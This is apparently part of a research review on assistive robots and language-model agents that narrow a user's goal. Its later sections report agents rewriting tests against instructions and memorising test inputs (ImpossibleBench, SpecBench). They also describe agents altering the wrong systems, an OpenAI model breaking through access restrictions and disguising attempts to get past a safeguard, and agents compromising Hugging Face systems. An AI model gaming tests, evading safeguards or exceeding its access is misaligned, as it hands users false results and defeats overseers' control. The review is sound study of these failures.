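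The participants didn't like the averaging method better than the conventional system. Asked on a seven-point scale whether they would want to use each one, they gave averaging a mean of 4.1 and the conventional system 4.9. In a direct comparison, where 1 favoured the conventional system and 7 favoured averaging, the mean was 2.9. These differences weren't significant with only ten people, but the participants did feel significantly less in control with averaging. One said the new method became a little faster with practice, but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Some of those who preferred averaging let the arm move mostly on its own and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred the conventional system often pushed against the help.

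*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) added two larger studies. In one, 23 able-bodied people used a commercial assistive arm to position a fork above one of three bites of food. Their joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so they had to keep switching modes to move in the others. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: steering unaided, getting help after the system predicted a single goal, getting help averaged over the possible goals, and leaving everything to the robot, which chose the bite.

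The tedious part was turning the fork to point downwards, and it came first, when the robot had little evidence of which bite the person wanted. The predicting system took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident, and gave no help for 69 per cent of the time. With averaging, the robot could help with the turn before the target was clear, because the fork has to point downwards for every bite, and people finished the whole job in 18.5 seconds on average. They also speared the right bite more often than with prediction or unaided steering, switched modes less and used the joystick less. Eight of the 22 people in the analysis never switched modes.

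This time users liked averaging more than prediction and ranked it higher, even though they again felt less in control. The robot that chose for itself was the fastest, but opinions of it varied widely, and one person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". On average, people ranked unaided steering above this robot, but the difference was not significant. With averaging, if the camera had located a bite slightly wrongly, the robot kept moving the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it.

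In the other study, 28 people tied ribbons round four boxes while a robot stamped the lids. The robot had to work on a different box from the person, so it needed to guess which one the person would go to next. The researchers compared averaging with committing to a box once the robot was 50 per cent confident, and with following a fixed order. They left out two people who hadn't followed the instructions.

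| Method | Robot's time (seconds) | Total time (seconds) | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 46.4 | 58.6 | 12 of 26 |
| Predict, then act | 56.7 | 60.6 | 8 of 26 |
| Averaging | 64.6 | 65.9 | 0 of 26 |

A collision was counted whenever the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's. Averaging avoided all collisions, and people spent less time idle than with the fixed order (0.46 seconds compared with 1.62). But it was the slowest method, partly because the other two could use a better motion planner. Ratings depended significantly on whether the person had experienced a collision, but not on the method.

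The two robot-arm studies are better evidence against waiting than against committing to a single target. The predicting system mostly waited until it was confident, like the maze agent that stands at the start and incurs a penalty of 9.4. The gift-wrapping study comes closer to testing commitment to a single target, because its comparison system chose one box and then ignored the person. That system finished sooner but collided with people in nearly a third of the trials. None of the studies involved a user who was unsure what she wanted, since the researchers assumed a fixed goal when they designed the arm's steering method.

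### Letting the user's actions settle the question

An agent is sometimes exactly right to assume that its doubt about the user's goal will end at the next step. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. The person wants one of two shapes, A or B. At one point, someone who wants A should place the next block at the side, while someone who wants B could equally well place it at the side or on top.

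Suppose the robot assumes that people choose as if they were working alone, picking at random between equally good moves. A block at the side is then twice as likely under A as under B, and the probability of A rises from b to

2b / (1 + b).

If b was 0.3, it rises only to 0.46, so the robot still rates B as more likely and builds it. Placing the block on top would only convince the robot that the goal is B, so the person has no way to get shape A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning the user can't correct it in time.

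Their remedy is a robot that expects people to choose informative moves. Someone who wanted B should place the block on top, because that leaves no doubt about the goal. The robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that the person wants A, even if it initially thought A was unlikely. They prove that a single round of this reasoning gives the best joint strategy in problems where every goal has its own distinguishing action.

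Other researchers doubt that robots should interpret people this way, because a robot can misread someone who isn't trying to signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot still responds more readily to what the person does, and so leaves her with more control. Either way, interpreting her actions as signals helps only if she already knows her goal. The user in the maze can't signal before the fourth step if she doesn't yet know what she wants.

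### When should the agent ask?

A question is worth asking if the answer might change what the agent does and the improvement outweighs the trouble of answering. In the maze, an agent that knew the goal from the start would take 6 − p steps on average. Without an answer, it takes 6 steps if p is at most 0.75 and an average of 9 − 4p if p is higher. The answer therefore saves an average of p steps when p is at most 0.75, and 3(1 − p) steps when p is higher.

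| Probability of goal 1 | Value of an answer (steps) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 |

The agent is most uncertain when p is 0.5, but an answer is most useful when p is 0.75, where the two routes are equally good. Javdani (2017), in *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, criticises methods that try to reduce uncertainty without considering how it affects the decision. For example, a robot pressing a button on a microwave needs to know the microwave's position only well enough to hit the button. Computing the best series of tests is extremely hard, but Javdani found simple step-by-step methods that provably come close. By the same reasoning, an assistant needn't ask whether the speaker will use the screen or the whiteboard while it is still carrying in chairs that both layouts require.

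These values assume that the user knows the answer. If she doesn't, she may say "goal 1" because it is more likely, and an agent that treats that answer as certain will choose the separate path. With p at 0.6, its expected cost is 6.6, compared with 6 if it hadn't asked. The question has led her to reduce her wish to a single target. An agent would do better to ask how sure she is and when she expects to know.

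Even a user who knows what she wants may be unable to state it precisely. Javdani and colleagues point out that people often choose from a continuous range, such as where to put an object down or how large a bite to cut. They also cite earlier evidence that collaboration suffers when people have to keep announcing their goals, and that people get frustrated when a system treats them as a source of answers. At each step, the assistant in *More Than Irrational (2025)* can do nothing, suggest an action or remind the user of something, and it weighs the benefits of intervening against the downsides.

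An assistant can also leave the final choice to the user. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems (2022)*, the assistant only gives advice, and the user is free to do something else. The assistant has to advise her without knowing what she wants or what biases affect her decisions. Giving only advice would address the complaints about lost control in the grasping study, but it is little use to someone who needs a robot arm to eat.

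## Do language-model agents narrow in the same way when given one success condition?

A language-model agent accepts hedges in words, so a user can tell it what a picture of the meeting room leaves out. She can write that twelve chairs is a guess, that one too few is worse than two too many, and that the whiteboard should stay within reach until the speaker decides. She doesn't have to reduce her wish to a single target state before the agent starts. Any narrowing happens later, either because a single test decides when the job is done or because training rewarded the model for passing such tests.

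Coding agents are the clearest case. A language model proposes a command or an edit, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the work is finished. Programmers often judge the work with tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. An agent that keeps editing until every test passes behaves as if its reward were

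r(s) = 1 if the code in state s passes every test, and 0 otherwise.

A reward for passing the tests is also all-or-nothing, but many different programs can earn it. An agent that pursued only this reward would neglect whatever the tests don't check.

But a coding agent also reads its instructions, and it can stop and report a problem, which a goal-conditioned agent can't. It has learned a lot from its training text about what people want, as GPT-4o's refusal to infect everyone with tumours suggests. The coding agent is more dangerous in one respect, because it can often rewrite the tests, while a robot in a maze can't move its target.

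### Tests that contradict the instructions

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made the tests and the instructions disagree to see which agents would follow. They adapted tasks from LiveCodeBench, which has short, self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs to fix in real projects with many files. In the "one-off" version of each task, one test requires a wrong answer, such as 5 where the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5. They told the agents to follow the written description and leave the tests alone. No program that fits the description can pass, so they counted every pass as cheating.

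GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench, but on only 2.9 per cent of those from LiveCodeBench. On the conflicting tasks, the cheating rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions and on whether the agent had another way to finish.

| Conflicting tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, loose instructions | 92% | Over 85% |
| Short problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
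| Real projects, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Real projects, strict instructions, option to stop and ask for help | 9% | 12% |

The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the description and also to pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so passing the tests was one way of obeying a contradictory order. But when Zhong and colleagues removed the second instruction, both models still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. The strict version told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. GPT-5 then almost never cheated on the short problems, so it could evidently leave a test failing when the instructions made clear that this was acceptable.

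Misunderstanding is a more plausible explanation on the real projects, where a contradiction is harder to spot and an agent might take the tests as a more exact statement of what the user wants. But it doesn't explain why agents changed the tests after being told not to. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79 per cent of their cheating on the conflicting tasks this way.

The option to stop let an agent submit a phrase asking for human help, which ended the task at once. Its large effect suggests the OpenAI models cheated partly because they had no other way to finish. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate, which was 50 per cent on these tasks without the option, changed much less. Letting agents try again after a failed submission instead raised the average cheating rate across all models from 33 to 38 per cent.

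The exact rates are less certain than they look, because an agent that edits a broken test file may only be repairing it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, leaves out 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because their altered test files are broken, and some don't compile.

Even so, this is good evidence of collapse in a language-model agent. The user's wish was in the instructions, but the agent acted on the tests instead. Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, so their experiment can't show where the tendency came from. Training that rewards passing tests would be an obvious cause. If that is the cause, changes in training can also weaken the tendency, which would fit their finding that newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

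### Tests that leave something out

In ordinary work, the tests are more likely to be incomplete than wrong. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. Each agent received a full description of the task and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

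Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. One of them, Claude Code, had a pass rate 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests, whichever of three methods it used to search for better versions of its program. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole gap to reward hacking, in which the agent exploits the measure of success instead of doing the job. They argue that a genuine solution would pass both sets of tests, since the hidden tests add no new requirements. But a program with bugs would also show a gap, even if the agent had made an honest attempt at the job. Suppose each of five features passes its own test but has a 5 per cent chance of failing when used with the others. A query that needs all five will work only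 0.95⁵ ≈ 77 per cent of the time, which leaves a gap of 23 percentage points without any reward hacking.

Two of their own results fit this explanation. The gap was larger for weaker models and for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. The memorised table is clearly a case of pursuing the tests at the expense of the task, but much of the remaining gap may come from limited ability. Either way, an agent that stops when the visible tests pass will hand the user unfinished work.

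A success test can also be slightly wrong by accident. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic process that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to improve its agreement with a grader. One of the grader's labels was reversed, so when the agent correctly pointed out missing tax clauses, the grader counted this as a false alarm. The process then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The faulty label would have produced only one wrong score if it had been used once, but the agent lost a useful ability because the process repeatedly revised its instructions to match the grader. The narrowing came from this process, not from the agent's own choices.

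### Keeping a level steady

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can follow aims that specify how much is enough. They used two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran each task ten times for 100 steps. At every step, the model received the current state and its latest reward, and replied with the amount it would consume or harvest.

In the simplest task, the models had to keep one quantity near a set point while random changes disturbed it, and both mostly succeeded. In the next, they had to keep two independent quantities near 100. They often managed this for a while and then drove one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding too much to the second quantity at step 42 and finished 227 above the target. In another, it raised the amount it added by five at almost every step until it was adding 325 at a time, and it finished nearly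 11,000 above the target.

In another task, the model divided ten units between two totals at each step, and each extra unit was worth less as its total grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run by dividing the units fairly evenly. From step 11 it gave all ten to the first total, and it ended with 1,076 in one and 154 in the other. Performance improved when the model was told that balance was beneficial, but some runs still went wrong.

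This looks like single-minded pursuit, even though both the instructions and the rewards favoured moderation. The models did best in the task that had only one target. The experiment therefore shows agents abandoning a balanced wish over time, but it doesn't test what happens when a user reduces such a wish to a single target.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including a habit of maximising acquired in training. They doubt that the models ran out of context, because the failures began long before the conversation reached its maximum length. A differently worded version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours imitation, in which the model continues the pattern of its recent answers instead of returning to the instructions. That would fit the accelerating run, where the amounts went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and so on, a series that a text predictor would continue. But the abstract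 doesn't explain why this happens only when there are several objectives.

The task also made recovery difficult because the models could add to a quantity but never subtract from it. After an overshoot, they could only wait for random changes to bring it down. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that runs that went wrong usually stayed wrong, though some runs succeeded to the end. The inability to subtract may partly explain why failures persisted, but it doesn't explain why a model would keep adding when it was already 200 above the target. The paper gives no overall failure rates, and both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how common the problem is today.

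### Vague instructions

An agent can also reduce an open instruction to a single target itself. Suppose a user writes "delete the old branch" and the project has four old branches (separate lines of work on the code). The instruction could refer to any of the four, and the agent narrows it if it picks one without asking.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. They built 69 tasks from documented incidents and tool behaviour, and wrote each task's instruction in 32 ways. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the object, and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. The project and the correct action stayed the same across all 32 versions of a task. A program then checked what the agent had changed.

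Across five combinations of agent and model, agents crossed a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, either by altering the wrong thing or by doing more than the task required. The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, but its introduction gives it as a share of runs in which the agent acted. Vagueness about the object was the main reason agents altered the wrong thing. Agents were hardly less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would damage shared or live systems.

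With four equally likely branches, a guess deletes the wrong one three times out of four. If a wrong deletion is 20 times as bad as having to answer a question, guessing is on average 15 times as bad as asking. An agent that weighed the possibilities would ask. However, Ji and colleagues ran the agents in an autonomous mode that didn't require approval for each action, so some may have assumed that nobody was available to answer. These results are directly relevant to collapse, but no success test caused it, since the agents received only the instruction.

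An instruction can also be clear and still leave out what matters. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose payments keep timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries each payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that does exactly what she asked will charge her customers twice.

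Their benchmark has 64 tasks of this kind, each with five true requirements that an agent can discover from the project. The user's first instruction never covers more than two of the five, and in 39 per cent of tasks it covers none. Liu and colleagues gave the same models the same incomplete instruction under two different prompts. One prompt told the model to treat the instruction as the complete specification, and the other told it to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate. In a third condition, the model received all the requirements. The table shows the share of requirements that each of three models met in its first submission.

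| Model | Instruction as complete specification | Instruction as evidence | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.9% | 48.8% | 88.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 34.7% | 68.8% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50.3% | 66.3% | 94.4% |

Taking the instruction as the whole aim lowered the share by 16 to 34 points for the eight strongest models. This test comes close to the experiment missing from the research on goal-conditioned agents, since it gives the agent an incomplete aim and then scores it by what the user needed. However, the second prompt also encouraged the models to run experiments and ask questions, and the extra investigation may account for some of the difference.

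Even with the better prompt, the share of tasks in which the models met all five requirements was 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when they had the full list. Counting only complete successes makes the loss look larger than counting each requirement met. For Kimi-K3, the share of complete successes fell by 53 points, but the share of requirements met fell by only 23.

Most of this remaining loss doesn't look like single-minded pursuit. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs and found that the agent had mishandled evidence about the requirements in 72 of them. In 25 of those, it replaced a documented project rule with its own. In another 21, it ran a check that showed the fault but never fixed it. Another 24 runs ended in breakdowns, such as repeating the same action until the budget ran out. Having the agent write a plan first didn't increase the number of complete successes for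 any of the three models they tried.

Incomplete instructions are also common in practice. In 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56 per cent of opening instructions omitted something that later proved necessary. Of the useful details added later, 52 per cent could have been inferred from the project.

When the answer isn't in the project, the agent has to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask for clarification when it is worthwhile. On a standard set of instructions, it asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of the vague ones. An agent that always asked would score 100 per cent on that measure, so its judgement on clear instructions matters too. Across all the instructions, clear and vague, it judged correctly whether a question was needed 84 per cent of the time.

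### Agents that don't stop

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) made tasks infeasible by removing a tool they depended on, so the right response was to give up. Even the best model carried on with 23.5 per cent of them, and carrying on often used two to five times as much text as stopping early. This resembles over-commitment, but an agent that hasn't noticed the missing tool will also carry on. Some tasks may still have been feasible, since GPT-5.5 received credit for completing 223 of them.

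OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes more troubling behaviour by a model the company built to work alone for long periods. In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the contest's rules were to publish them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules and spent an hour finding a way past restrictions meant to prevent outside access.

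The conflict between the two instructions explains why the model might have thought it should publish the results, but not why it broke through the restrictions, which neither instruction told it to do. Earlier models had given up on publishing. OpenAI describes them as less persistent, but they had also failed to find a way out, so they may have given up partly because they were less capable.

In the other case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem, and the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a safeguard blocked it, it disguised what it was doing and tried again. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the safeguard. Misunderstanding is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the case looks much more like an agent putting success ahead of everything else.

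Lost context probably explains some of the other incidents. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them keep to the user's wishes for longer. An agent that has forgotten a restriction needs a reminder, but one that remembers it and works around it needs different training or closer supervision. OpenAI chose which incidents to describe, so they can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour happens.

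*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) mentions a more serious case, in which agents compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a major AI platform. Their tasks were impossible under their configuration, and they looked for workarounds instead of reporting the problem. This resembles the cheating in ImpossibleBench, but it had consequences outside the test. The account is too brief to show whether the agents knew they had gone beyond their task.

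OpenAI paused access to its long-running model and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because a series of steps can have an unacceptable result even when each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity.
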